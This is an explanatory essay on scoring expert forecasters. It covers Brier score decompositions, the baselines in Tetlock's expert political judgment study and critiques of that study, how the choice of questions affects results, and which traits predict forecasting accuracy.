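*Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) extends Murphy's decomposition to data like this. The tournament's official score averaged the daily scores within each question and then averaged across questions. This gives each daily forecast a weight of 1/(J × n), where J is the number of questions and n is the number of days its question was open. Merkle and Hartman proved that the decomposition still works with such weights. The assessor adds up weights wherever the original formula counts forecasts, both for the size of each group and for the share of its events that happened.

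Another fix lets the same formula score questions with different numbers of outcomes. If the question with the most outcomes has five, a yes-or-no question gets three dummy outcomes that always have a forecast of 0 and never happen. These don't change its score.

Merkle and Hartman randomly shuffle the order of the outcomes within each question, calculate the decomposition, and repeat this many times. They average the results so that calibration and discrimination no longer depend on the arbitrary choice of which outcome to list first.

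They also allow for outcomes with a natural order. If Canadian growth ends up in the top band, an expert who gave the three bands, from lowest to highest, probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 was closer than one who gave them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, but the ordinary quadratic score is the same for both. The ordered version scores the probability that growth lands in a given band or any lower one, giving the first expert 0.265 and the second 0.37.

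Merkle and Hartman applied these methods to four forecasting systems that had answered the same 76 questions. The questions were open for 118 days on average. The scores here use the doubled scale and come from forecasts rounded to the nearest tenth.

| System | Calibration error | Discrimination | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.607 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.597 | 0.321 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.573 | 0.334 |
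| 4 | 0.136 | 0.553 | 0.351 |

Systems 1 and 4 had nearly the same score for opposite reasons. System 1 had the best discrimination of the four and the worst calibration, so a simple correction like the one Mandel and Barnes used might improve its score a lot. System 4 was already the best calibrated and needed better information about the events.

Small differences in such a table deserve little weight. Grouping the forecasts to the nearest 0.05 instead of the nearest 0.1 moved System 2's calibration error and discrimination by about 0.02 each, twice the gap in discrimination between Systems 1 and 2. Merkle and Hartman also give intervals for the differences between systems, but these reflect only the random shuffling, not luck in how the 76 questions turned out.

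Merkle and Hartman acknowledge a more basic limit of the method, which is that shuffling changes what the indices mean. For yes-or-no questions, the overall frequency b always ends up near 0.5, whatever the events were, so a forecaster gets credit for discrimination merely by knowing that coups are rare. In the coup example, shuffling would leave the flattering 64% unchanged. The method also requires everyone to have answered the same questions at the same times, so it can't directly compare volunteers who choose what to forecast. Where a set of questions shares the same outcomes, Merkle and Hartman suggest keeping those outcomes in a fixed order to preserve the real base rate. An assessor with enough questions on coups could also run the decomposition on those questions alone, which would give the forecaster who always says 0.1 a discrimination of zero.

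## Which baselines to compare experts with, and how Tetlock's experts did

Tetlock compared his experts with several baselines, ranging from giving every outcome the same probability to the statistical models that economists fit to long runs of data. The baselines use different amounts of information, so beating one shows something different from beating another. He also compared the experts with undergraduates and with experts from other fields.

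### Equal guessing

Giving every outcome the same probability requires only a list of the outcomes, and on a three-outcome question it always scores 0.67. An expert who beats that score must know something relevant, but perhaps only that most governments survive the year.

Tetlock and Gardner's *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* describes the dart-throwing chimp as a metaphor for a baseline. The metaphor is slightly misleading, because a real dart would land on one outcome. Treated as a forecast of 100%, the dart scores 0 when it is right, a third of the time, and 2 when it is wrong. Its average is 1.33, twice as bad as the equal guess. Many accounts of the study use "random guessing" for both the dart throw and the equal guess, which makes the baseline sound easier to beat than it is.

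### Base rates

A base-rate forecast also requires a record of past cases. An expert who beats that forecast knows something about the particular case, or has realised that the future will differ from the past.

It is hard to decide which cases are comparable when calculating a base rate. *Chimps (with training) Better at Forecasting* (2005) lists among Tetlock's questions whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would oust Gorbachev. For the second, a forecaster could count coups against Soviet leaders, communist leaders or heads of government anywhere, and each count would give a different base rate. Tetlock tried a "restrictive" rule and an "expansive" one, which, as the names suggest, used narrower and wider sets of cases from the recent past. A third rule, the "contemporary" base rate, used frequencies from the whole period, including the events that the experts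 were trying to predict. No forecaster could have known these frequencies in advance, but the rule shows how much base rates could have helped at best.

Past base rates can do worse than assigning every outcome an equal probability if the world changes. Suppose "no change" used to be the right answer 80% of the time, with "more" and "less" at 10% each, and the frequencies then shift to 50%, 25% and 25%. A forecaster who keeps using the old frequencies scores 0.76 on average, against 0.67 for equal probabilities. A forecaster who knew the new ones would score 0.63.

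### No change, or more of the same

Other simple rules use only recent data on the particular case. If inflation is 3%, a no-change rule predicts that it will stay near 3%. A trend rule predicts a further rise if inflation has just risen from 2% to 3%. Tetlock used a cautious and an aggressive version of such rules, which he called "case-specific extrapolation". The aggressive version presumably put more probability on the trend continuing.

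To beat these rules, an expert has to predict turning points, or at least recognise which trends are about to weaken. It seems fair to expect this of a specialist, because anyone can extrapolate a trend from published figures.

### Formal time-series models

The most demanding baseline was a set of *generalised autoregressive distributed lag models*. These predict a variable from its own earlier values ("autoregressive") and from earlier values of other variables, whose effects they spread over several periods ("distributed lag"). Higher interest rates, for example, may slow an economy for more than one year.

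A small model of Canadian growth might look like this, with invented numbers:

growth next year = 1.0 + 0.5 × (growth this year) + 0.2 × (growth last year) − 0.2 × (rise in interest rates this year) − 0.1 × (rise in interest rates last year)

A statistician chooses the weights that best fit earlier years, then puts in the latest figures. If growth was 3% this year and 2.5% last year, and interest rates rose by one percentage point in each, the model predicts growth of 2.7%. The statistician then uses the size of the model's past errors to turn this prediction into probabilities. If those errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the chance is 17% for growth below 1.75%, 29% for growth above 3.25% and 54% for growth between those figures.

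An expert who beats such a model either has information that isn't in the data or uses the same data better. But the model needs a long numerical record, which exists for inflation but not for the secession of Quebec.

### How the experts compared with the rules

Hal Finney copied the average results from the book into *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. The results are composite accuracy scores, where higher is better and the experts' average is zero.

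| Forecaster or rule | Information used | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Expansive base rate | Wider set of past cases | −0.045 |
| Restrictive base rate | Narrower set of past cases | −0.025 |
| Equal guess | List of outcomes | −0.01 |
| Experts | Whatever they knew | 0.00 |
| Contemporary base rate | Frequencies that include the future | 0.00 |
| Aggressive extrapolation | Recent trend in each case | 0.025 |
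| Cautious extrapolation | Recent trend in each case | 0.035 |
| Distributed lag models | Long records of several variables | 0.07 |

The experts beat the equal guess by 0.01 and lost to the formal models by 0.07, so their score was about an eighth of the way from the equal guess to the models. Finney's figures are all multiples of 0.005, which suggests that he read them off a chart. The experts' lead over the equal guess could therefore easily be slightly larger or smaller. Other summaries of the book rank them in the same order. Steve LeCompte, who reviewed it chapter by chapter for the investment site CXO Advisory, writes that the average forecaster barely beat the chimp, beat or tied some algorithms, and lost badly to the better statistical ones.

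On this score, the experts beat both rules that used past base rates, as did the equal guess, and they tied with the rule that used information from the future. Only the simple rules that continued each case's own recent trend clearly beat them. People often summarise the study by saying that experts lost to base rates, but Tetlock and colleagues wrote more carefully that experts had trouble beating base-rate extrapolation on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators.

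The contemporary rule also shows that forecasters had little to gain from base rates, since even perfect knowledge of the overall frequencies improved on equal guessing by only 0.01. A forecaster can learn from base rates that a quarter of governments will fall, but would gain more from knowing which ones will.

The formal models were much better at this. Finney quotes Tetlock as saying that the best human forecasters could hardly predict more than 20% of the variability in outcomes, while the models explained 47% on average. This compares the best people with the average model, so the gap between typical people and typical models must have been wider. But if Tetlock could build models only for subjects with long numerical records, some of the gap may reflect easier questions. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, also warn that sophisticated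 algorithms tend to work well and then suddenly fail, as happened at Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that collapsed in 1998.

*The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* reports that the experts forecast poorly in every domain, over both short and long periods. Their accuracy fell as the events became more distant, and Tetlock and colleagues add that how quickly it fell depended on the region, the moment in history and the kind of outcome.

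### Why the equal guess has perfect calibration

The equal guess is a misleading standard for calibration because its calibration across all outcomes is always perfect. Exactly one of the three listed outcomes of each question occurs, so exactly a third of all outcomes across all questions occur. The equal guess gives each outcome a probability of one third, which matches that rate even for questions about a country the forecaster has never heard of. Its discrimination is zero, because it never gives one outcome a higher probability than another.

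In Murphy's formula, b is one third, so the equal guess's score of b(1 − b) is 0.222. This is the average per outcome, a third of the summed score of 0.67. A forecaster beats the equal guess only if their discrimination is greater than their calibration error.

Two hypothetical experts always give a probability of 0.8 to the outcome they favour and 0.1 to each of the other two. The first expert's favoured outcome happens 60% of the time and the second's 50%. The other two outcomes split the remaining cases equally.

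| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Score per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal guess | 0 | 0 | 0.222 |
| First expert | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.207 |
| Second expert | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.253 |
| Second expert, corrected to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.208 |

Both experts are less well calibrated than the equal guess, as almost anyone would be. Only the first has a better overall score than the equal guess, but the second still picks outcomes better than chance, since their favourite happens half the time and a random pick would be right only a third of the time. When the second expert's overconfidence is corrected, as in the last row, their forecasts comfortably beat the equal guess.

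Tetlock's experts seem to have gained about as much from discrimination as they lost through calibration error. Mandel and Barnes's comparison implies a typical gap of about 17 percentage points between the experts' probabilities and the observed frequencies, which is a calibration error of about 0.029. To offset that error, an expert on three-outcome questions needs a normalised discrimination of about 13%. According to Finney, the best group of forecasters reached 20% and the worst group stayed below 7%. These figures come from separate calculations, so the match is only rough, but they are consistent with the average expert barely beating the equal guess.

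An assessor can remove the equal guess's automatic advantage by checking calibration separately for each type of outcome. If "no change" happens half the time, a forecaster who always gives it a probability of one third is 17 percentage points too low.

### Impossible events and sure things

The study's most quoted figures concern the experts' most confident forecasts. About 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered sure things did not, according to a press review of *Superforecasting*, the later book by Tetlock and Gardner. The review takes these figures from Tetlock's 2005 book. Epstein also gives 15% for the first figure, and says that more than a quarter of the sure things didn't happen.

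Epstein's 15% figure is for events the experts called "impossible or nearly impossible", though many people remember it as covering only "impossible" events. On Tetlock's eleven-step scale, the lowest rating above 0 was 0.1. If the figure includes events rated 0.1, some of them would have happened even if the experts had been perfectly calibrated, so the experts' error was smaller than 15 points. The 27% figure is easier to interpret because a sure thing should never fail.

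These failures are bad, but the forecasts still contained information. When questions have three possible outcomes, the average outcome happens 33% of the time. Outcomes that the experts considered almost impossible happened less than half as often as that, and outcomes they considered certain happened more than twice as often.

If the figures do come from three-outcome questions, even these notorious forecasts beat the equal guess. Giving a probability of 1 to outcomes that happen 73% of the time gets a quadratic score of 0.27 per outcome, which is better than the equal guess's 0.35. Giving a probability of 0 to outcomes that happen 15% of the time scores 0.15, slightly better than the equal guess's 0.16. Had the experts been less overconfident and said 0.73 and 0.15, they would have done better still, scoring 0.20 and 0.13.

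### Too much change

LeCompte reports that forecasters in general overestimated the probability that the status quo would change, and that experts working in their own field did this more than outsiders.

This is consistent with the 15% figure, because experts can overestimate change on average and still dismiss some events that happen. Suppose experts consider 200 possible upheavals. They call 100 of them impossible, and 15 of those happen. They give each of the other 100 a 60% chance, and 25 of those happen. The experts were too dismissive of the first hundred, but their average forecast across all 200 was 30%, and only 20% of the upheavals happened.

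One possible explanation for why specialists do worse than outsiders is that they can think of more ways for change to happen. LeCompte describes a separate exercise in which imagining a scenario made people think it more likely. The effect was stronger for experts than for outsiders, and stronger for change than for the status quo. Tetlock and colleagues suggest another explanation, that specialists have a career interest in making their subject look important. A specialist in nuclear proliferation, for instance, may be inclined to see a high risk of nuclear weapons spreading.

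Whatever the cause, the bias helps explain why the extrapolation rules did so well. They predict that each case will continue as before, which on these questions was a better starting point than the experts' expectations. The bias is also fairly easy to correct. Someone who asks a specialist whether a regime will collapse could reasonably shift the answer somewhat towards "no", unless that specialist's record shows no such bias.

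### Students and dilettantes

Tetlock used Berkeley undergraduates to represent unsophisticated forecasters. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, calls their performance "truly woeful" and complains that commentary on the book rarely mentions it. The experts barely beat the equal guess, and the students did far worse than the experts, so the students must have done worse than if they had given every outcome a probability of one third. They may still have known something but been much too confident about it, like the second expert in the table above.

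Collins concludes that anyone alarmed by the experts' results should be more alarmed by the general public's. That goes a bit further than the evidence, because the comparison group was students at a selective university, who differ from the public in many ways. A middle-aged voter who follows the news might have done better. But the comparison shows that the experts had an advantage over educated people with little knowledge of the subject.

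The other human baseline was experts answering questions outside their own field, whom Tetlock called *dilettantes*. They were as well educated as the specialists, so any difference between the two groups should mostly reflect specialist knowledge.

LeCompte reports that experts performed about as well as dilettantes on average, and Tetlock and colleagues say that specialists struggled to beat "trespassers from other fields". Collins adds that subject knowledge raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. This matters more to someone choosing an adviser than the narrow win over the equal guess, because a specialist will probably sound surer than a well-informed generalist without being right more often.

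In *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes Tetlock's interpretation that the predictive returns to knowledge diminish "disconcertingly quickly". The dilettantes are the closest the study came to testing Kahneman's attentive newspaper readers, and they were probably a stronger group than most subscribers.

But some people were consistently better than others. According to LeCompte, those who did well on short-term forecasts also did well on long-term ones, and those who did well in their own field also did well outside it. Pure luck would not have produced this pattern. Much of the difference was related to thinking style. The more eclectic "foxes" beat the equal guess, while the "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, did worse than it.

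### Common misreadings

On average, Tetlock's experts scored slightly better than the equal guess. The most common mistake is to say that they did no better than chance, or even worse. The journalist Jonah Lehrer wrote that pundits picked the right answer less than 33% of the time, so a dart-throwing chimp would have beaten the vast majority of them. But the experts gave probabilities to all three outcomes and did not have to pick one. One large group of them did score worse than the equal guess, which may be where such claims come from. Even a forecaster in that group could have beaten a chimp throwing real darts, which picks one outcome at random and would average a score of 1.33.

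Tetlock and colleagues noted in 2014 that writers often cite the study as showing that experts' predictions cannot outperform random guessing. In 2023 they said the study had not shown this. They also rejected the claim that it had proved forecasting futile beyond three or five years, because its main questions extended no further.

A second claim, that experts are no better than anyone else, holds only against a fairly select group. The publisher's page for the book quotes a *Toronto Star* columnist who wrote that television experts are "no better than the rest of us" at prediction, and Menand uses the same phrase. The people who matched the specialists were highly trained professionals working outside their field, while undergraduates, who had neither the training nor the experience, did far worse.

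The experts' large lead over the undergraduates suggests that early learning helps a great deal, even if later learning adds little. This is evidence against the claim with the most practical consequences, that knowledge is worthless. Gardner and Tetlock do write that the predictive value added by doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes is "not zero but it is disconcertingly close to zero", but they are comparing people who hold these distinctions with attentive readers of a good newspaper, who already know a lot.

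The study also tested only one use of expertise, forecasting. A specialist who can't predict next year's inflation better than a trend line may still know what caused the last crisis, which official statistics to distrust and what data a model needs. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock said that Gove's use of the findings to dismiss warnings about Brexit was a "somewhat dangerous misreading". He thought it dangerous to ignore the experts completely, though he didn't claim that they would be right about Brexit.

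Caplan had a similar fear when the book came out, predicting in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* that crackpots would use it to demand equal time for intelligent design and protectionism. He accepts that experts make overconfident predictions about controversial questions, but says the study does not show them to be overconfident about their core findings.

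## How the choice of questions and experts changes the result

Caplan also had a more technical complaint. He thought that Tetlock's way of choosing questions made the experts look worse than they are.

### How Tetlock chose questions

Tetlock's questions to the experts had to be clear enough for his clairvoyant to answer and had to offer a complete list of outcomes. They also had to pass the "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test, a phrase from his methodological appendix that Caplan quotes on Econlib. A dumb question is one whose answer any specialist would think obvious, such as whether the army will overthrow the British government next year.

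A rule against obvious questions makes sense because the participants were volunteers, and a long list of such questions might have driven them away. Obvious questions also do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. If everyone gives a British coup a probability of 0.001, everyone gets the same score. The rule therefore suits a researcher who wants to know which experts forecast best, but it causes problems when readers use the same scores to judge how good experts are in general, or whether they can beat random guessing.

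### Caplan's objection

Caplan's summary of his review essay, on Econlib (2007), is that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps".

The questions were too hard, he argues, because the typical expert in the field decides what counts as a dumb question. The rule therefore removes the questions on which experts solidly agree, where they would beat guessing by the most. A reader of his earlier post compared this to betting on American football, where bettors predict whether the champions will beat a weak team by more than the bookmakers' margin, not just whether they will win.

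The second half of the complaint is that the choice of listed outcomes also affects the result. Someone has to decide where "less" ends and "more" begins, and a sensible choice helps the chimp a lot by leaving out absurd predictions. For example, Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that nobody offered the chimp the option of a million per cent growth in GDP.

Suppose a country's annual growth follows a bell curve with an average of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. About 31%, 38% and 31% of years then fall in the three bands from the Canadian example (below 1.75%, 1.75% to 3.25%, and above 3.25%). A forecaster who knows these frequencies exactly would score 0.663 on average, compared with 0.667 for the equal guess. If the bands were instead below −5%, −5% to 10%, and above 10%, nearly every year would fall in the middle band. Anyone with a rough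 idea of how economies behave would then score close to 0, while the equal guess would still score 0.667.

Caplan is right that the small gap between experts and the equal guess depends partly on how Tetlock drew the categories. He slightly overstates the first half of his case, because the rule was not to ask dumb questions "too often", so some were allowed, and most of the answers in the side exercises were zero.

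The political scientist Paul Quirk developed the objection in a 2010 symposium on the book in the journal *Critical Review*. He agreed that random guessing is inherently hard to beat on Tetlock's tasks, and extended the argument from forecasts to advice. Experts are notorious for disagreeing, but Quirk thinks they still share a core of fairly reliable information on many areas of public policy, and that politicians overlook it because they seize on whichever extreme view suits them. If he is right, a test made up of disputed questions measures experts on the subjects where they are least useful.

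Buturovic (2010), in *Putting Political Experts to the Test*, took the opposing view in the same symposium. The experts had failed at tasks that look simpler than working out what a policy will do, such as saying whether GDP growth would fall within a broad range, so Buturovic saw little reason to trust them on the harder question.

The challenge is fair, but forecasting growth may not be the easier task. The economist John Cochrane argues on Cato Unbound that people who understand many of the causes at work still forecast badly, because so many other shocks hit the economy. In the example above, suppose an economist knows for certain that a new policy will cut growth by half a percentage point, which is a large effect. That knowledge would raise the probability of the lowest band from 31% to 43% but improve the expected score by only 0.027. Someone could understand the policy perfectly and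 hardly stand out in Tetlock's data. The study therefore leaves the consensus findings that Caplan wants to protect largely untested, and it doesn't show that they are right.

### What easy questions do to the scores

Suppose an expert scores 0.22 on a set of hard yes-or-no questions, where the equal guess scores 0.25 and a base-rate rule scores 0.24. Now add the same number of easy questions, on which the expert and the base-rate rule both give the likelier answer a probability of 0.98, and that answer is correct 98% of the time. Both score 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98² = 0.0196 on the easy questions, while the equal guess still scores 0.25.

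| Questions | Expert | Equal guess | Base-rate rule | Expert's lead over equal guess | Expert's lead over base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Easy only | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Half of each | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The expert knows no more in the last row than in the first, but the lead over guessing has more than quadrupled and the lead over base rates has halved. An assessor could therefore add easy questions and make the expert look better by reporting the lead over guessing, or worse by reporting the lead over base rates. Nobody can put a number on the expert's skill without specifying the questions and the baseline.

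If Tetlock had asked more easy questions, the experts would have beaten random guessing by a wide margin. They would probably still have lost to the extrapolation rules and formal models, which beat them on the questions he did ask. If the rules also get the easy questions right, adding those questions narrows the gap but does not put the experts ahead.

The exception is a question that is easy for experts and hard for the base-rate rule. For example, if the constitution bars a president from another term, a rule based on all sitting presidents might still give a 60% chance that the president will be in office after the election, while every specialist says 2%. If 2% is correct, the specialists' expected score is 0.02 and the rule's is 0.36. If a tenth of all questions were like this, the experts' average lead would grow by about 0.034, which is more than the expert in the table gains over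 base rates on hard questions. Caplan's objection is therefore much stronger if the excluded questions included many of this kind. When Caplan first made the objection, the economist Robin Hanson commented that it was "a fine hypothesis" and that he hoped someone would test it.

Tetlock has since come fairly close to doing so. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues returned to the old questions about nuclear weapons and borders, partly to give forecasters a "sporting chance". Borders and nuclear status change slowly and rarely, with known warning signs. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later reply to critics, reports that experts and non-experts alike beat chance by wide margins.

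The measure in that reply is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a forecaster gave a higher chance to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Every group scored at least 0.89 on nuclear weapons and at least 0.75 on borders.

Tetlock's team suggests that most of these questions may have been easy compared with those about faster-moving subjects in other tournaments, or that the professionals may have been unusually gifted. The first explanation seems likelier, since the forecasts came from the same project in which experts did about as well as the chimp. The comparison is imperfect, because the AUC ignores calibration, on which the experts in the main study did so badly. A high AUC also doesn't prove expertise. The participants could certainly tell cases apart,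 since a forecaster who gives every country the same probability gets 0.5, but a crude rule that flagged every country with a known weapons programme might have done as well.

On the wider dispute, Tetlock's view is now close to Caplan's. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he denies that subject experts are useless and says that how useful they are depends on the category of question. The two still disagree about who caused the populist misreading of the book. Caplan thinks the book should have repeated that "however bad experts seem, laymen are far worse". Tetlock blames the media and the "know-nothings" who believed them, in an introduction to the 2017 edition quoted by the New Statesman.

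### Whether Tetlock tested the right people

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, accepts the finding that experts forecast badly but objects to whom Tetlock counted as an expert. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), he argues that Tetlock recruited people for their knowledge of facts, when prediction depends on a tested method for getting from facts to outcomes. Someone who has spent a career studying China knows its history and politics, but may know less about how leaders bargain than someone who has studied negotiation in general.

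This is a reasonable limit on what we can conclude about political science from the study. It matters less for deciding whether to trust the people governments and newspapers usually consult, because Tetlock recruited roughly those people. He also tested one family of methods, distributed lag models, which beat every group of humans.

Bueno de Mesquita's own method comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He places the possible outcomes of a decision on a line, for example from 0 for no concession to 100 for full concession. He then asks specialists to identify the players who want to influence the decision and to say what outcome each player favours now, how much influence they have, how much they care about this issue compared with others, and how flexible they are. He doesn't ask the specialists what will happen. A computer model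 simulates rounds of bargaining in which the players change their positions, and produces a forecast with a range of probabilities around it.

The best-known claim for the method is that the CIA found it 90% accurate. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, who reviewed forecasts on subjects such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran. But according to Bueno de Mesquita, the model and the specialists who supplied its data both predicted the right direction 90% of the time. The model was more precise, getting the outcome exactly right about 60% of the time, twice as often as the specialists.

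Tetlock called the record impressive in a 2009 review, but had two reservations, which Bueno de Mesquita quotes at length. One is that a hit rate means little on its own. If Phoenix is dry on nine days out of ten, anyone who always predicts a dry day will be right 90% of the time, and anyone who predicts war every year will never miss a war. Bueno de Mesquita replies that his topics were difficult and controversial. They were, but a controversial topic can still produce an easy question. One of his examples is "What policy is Egypt likely to adopt toward Israel?", and "the same as last year" would often have been a good answer. To know how hard the questions were, we would need to know how well someone who always predicted no change would have scored on the same list.

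Tetlock's other reservation is that beating individual experts is "no grand feat", since averaging their forecasts often does that. The model combines information from several specialists, so some of its advantage may come from pooling rather than game theory. An assessor could test this by asking the same specialists for their own forecasts and comparing the model's forecasts with their average.

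Bueno de Mesquita took up the challenge of beating a simple baseline by testing his model on about 100 countries. Using only data from 1980, the model predicted how democratic each country would be in every year from 1981 to 2008. The baseline prediction was that each country would keep its 1980 score. The baseline was more accurate in the 1980s, but the model caught up around 1990 and was generally more accurate after that.

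The result is interesting but weaker than it looks. He introduced this version of the model in a 2009 book, when the outcomes were already known, so they could have influenced him even though the model's inputs were old. Much of what happened after 1990 was a single wave of democratisation at the end of the Cold War, so the hundred countries are far from a hundred separate tests. A rule that predicted a slow drift towards democracy everywhere might also have beaten "no change".

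His record in contests against other methods is harder to dismiss. In Cato Unbound's *The Tests Are Underway*, he describes a 2003 competition in which the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency tested about six quantitative approaches over two years on the same questions about al-Qaeda's tactics and targets. He says his approach won and cost the least. On European Union decisions, his model did best in 1994, other models did better in a larger test in 2006, and his newer model then did better on the 2006 data. He and other researchers have also published hundreds of forecasts from his and other models in academic journals and books, generally before the outcomes were known.

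Hanson still doesn't accept this as the open competition that Tetlock asked for. He points out in Cato Unbound's *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (2011) that the six approaches were probably all of one type, with no eclectic human forecasters among them. Journal publications don't solve the problem either. A forecaster who picks the questions has an advantage even when acting in good faith, and other people can't submit rival forecasts because they don't know in advance which topics Bueno de Mesquita will choose, or when.

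Bueno de Mesquita was willing to enter the intelligence-funded tournament that began in 2011, and gave Tetlock dozens of his students' forecasts to compare with others. But in Cato Unbound's *IARPA and Open Testing Methods* (2011) he worries that the organisers' questions may not suit his method, which needs outcomes arranged along a line. He finds yes-or-no questions mostly uninteresting because they leave no room for compromise. This is another form of Caplan's problem, since a question's format can favour one kind of forecaster. An assessor could probably still score his method on yes-or-no questions. If the model gives a 70% chance that the outcome will land above 60 on the line, the assessor can score that as a 70% forecast of "yes" to the question "Will it land above 60?"

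### Choosing questions for a real assessment

Anyone who wants to measure an expert should fix the questions, the listed outcomes and the baselines before seeing any forecasts. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock see no reason why people who disagree can't settle on a fair test beforehand. Settling on the test first removes the temptation to drop a question as "dumb" because an expert got it right, or as "unfair" because the expert got it wrong.

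The expert shouldn't choose the questions either. Suppose two people are equally skilled and would each score 0.22 on hard questions and 0.02 on easy ones. If one answers equal numbers of both and the other answers only easy ones, their averages will be 0.12 and 0.02. If people can't answer every question, the assessor needs a rule for scoring the ones they leave out. The forum discussion *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions* describes a rule used for superforecasters, the people with the best records in Tetlock's later tournament. Anyone who skips a question receives the group's median score on it, so avoiding hard questions doesn't in itself improve a person's average, though fewer superforecasters answer the most uncertain ones.

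The questions should come from the decisions the expert will advise on. A foreign ministry that wants an adviser on West Africa could list the decisions it took on the region last year, draw thirty at random, and write a question about the most important uncertainty in each. Some of these questions will be easy, and the test should include them about as often as they come up in the job. An adviser who raises false alarms about stable countries wastes the ministry's time, and a test with only hard questions might not reveal this habit. The draw should also cover several countries and subjects, so that one surprise doesn't decide the result.

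This works less well for a large question that comes up once, such as whether a new technology will cause a catastrophe. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for such questions on the debate about risks from AI. Experts propose the nearer-term questions whose answers would be most informative about the large one. These nearer-term questions are good for finding out who is right in a dispute, but they are a poor sample of an adviser's ordinary work, so a score on them shouldn't replace a score on that work.

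Finally, the assessor should report how difficult the questions were. The simplest way is to list the expert's score beside the scores of the equal guess, the base rate and a no-change rule on the same questions. It also helps to state how many questions the base-rate rule answered with more than 95% confidence, and to score the expert separately on those and on the rest. A ministry would then see, for example, that the expert beat base rates by 0.02 on the hard questions and not at all on the easy ones, and could decide whether that lead justifies the expert's salary.

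## Which visible traits predict accuracy

People choosing an expert can see traits such as a doctorate, twenty years in the field, a security clearance, regular television appearances and a confident way of talking, but few ever see accuracy scores. Tetlock compared most of these traits with his experts' accuracy and found that hardly any helped identify the better forecasters.

### Credentials, fame and ideology

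According to Finney's summary of the book, accuracy had no statistically significant correlation with education, years of experience, working inside or outside a university, or access to classified information. In a sample of 284 people, a correlation of about 0.12 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) would be significant at the usual 5% level. These traits could still matter a little, but a strong effect would probably have shown up.

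The experts were already well qualified, so this result helps a buyer choose between someone with twelve years' experience and someone with twenty-five, but not between someone with twelve years and someone with none.

Among these background traits, fame had the strongest relationship with accuracy, and it was mildly negative. LeCompte adds that experts who appeared more in the media were also more overconfident. In his interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock blames the media's preference for pundits who tell a powerful story with great confidence. On average, these pundits forecast worse than duller colleagues who see both sides. Fame may also make people bolder. Either way, it makes sense to trust a famous expert's certainty somewhat less, but the effect is too weak to justify rejecting someone for being well known.

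Experts' politics made little difference to their accuracy. The Long Now Foundation (2007) reports that conservatives did as well as liberals, and optimists as well as pessimists. Finney, however, mentions a weak but significant relationship between accuracy and optimism about human potential. Moderates generally did somewhat better than extremists.

Specialising in the region or subject of the forecast made almost no difference on average, because foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it and hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs.

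### The fox and hedgehog scale

Tetlock took the names "fox" and "hedgehog" from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who was quoting the Greek poet Archilochus: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." Tetlock placed experts between these two extremes using a questionnaire about how they think. The experts classified themselves in Berlin's terms and said whether they agreed, for example, that politics is more like a cloud than a clock, that they were eager to hear other opinions even after making up their minds, and that indecisive people annoyed them.

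Tetlock used factor analysis to combine the answers. This method finds answers that tend to go together and gives the most weight to the items that best fit the shared pattern. An expert's place on the scale is the weighted sum of their answers. The weights came from the answers alone, so Tetlock had not tuned the scale to predict accuracy.

Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs. On the composite accuracy score, foxes got 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025. This gap of 0.04 is half the distance between the equal guess and the formal models. Foxes were better at both calibration and discrimination, but they were less accurate than the extrapolation rules. Gardner and Tetlock describe the two groups as overlapping, so some hedgehogs must have scored higher than some foxes.

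Finney reports that the relationship was significant at the 1% level, but Tetlock also examined at least eight other traits, which weakens the evidence. If nine independent traits all had no relationship to accuracy, there would still be about a 9% chance that at least one would pass a test at that level. The finding therefore needed a second test on new people.

### Why hedgehogs did worst in their own field

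Hedgehogs made especially weak long-range forecasts in their own field, where their knowledge should have helped them most. According to LeCompte, this is because the errors in a rigid theory grow as hedgehogs project it further ahead, and because hedgehogs think less flexibly about a subject the more they know about it.

Suppose a hedgehog believes that a certain kind of regime is bound to collapse, and gives it a 20% chance of collapsing within one year and a 90% chance within five. If the true chance is 3% a year, or about 14% over five years, the one-year forecast adds 0.03 to the expected quadratic score and the five-year forecast adds 0.58. A hedgehog from another field may hold the same theory but give a more cautious answer because they know fewer facts that seem to support it. This fits LeCompte's observation that hedgehogs overpredicted change more than foxes did.

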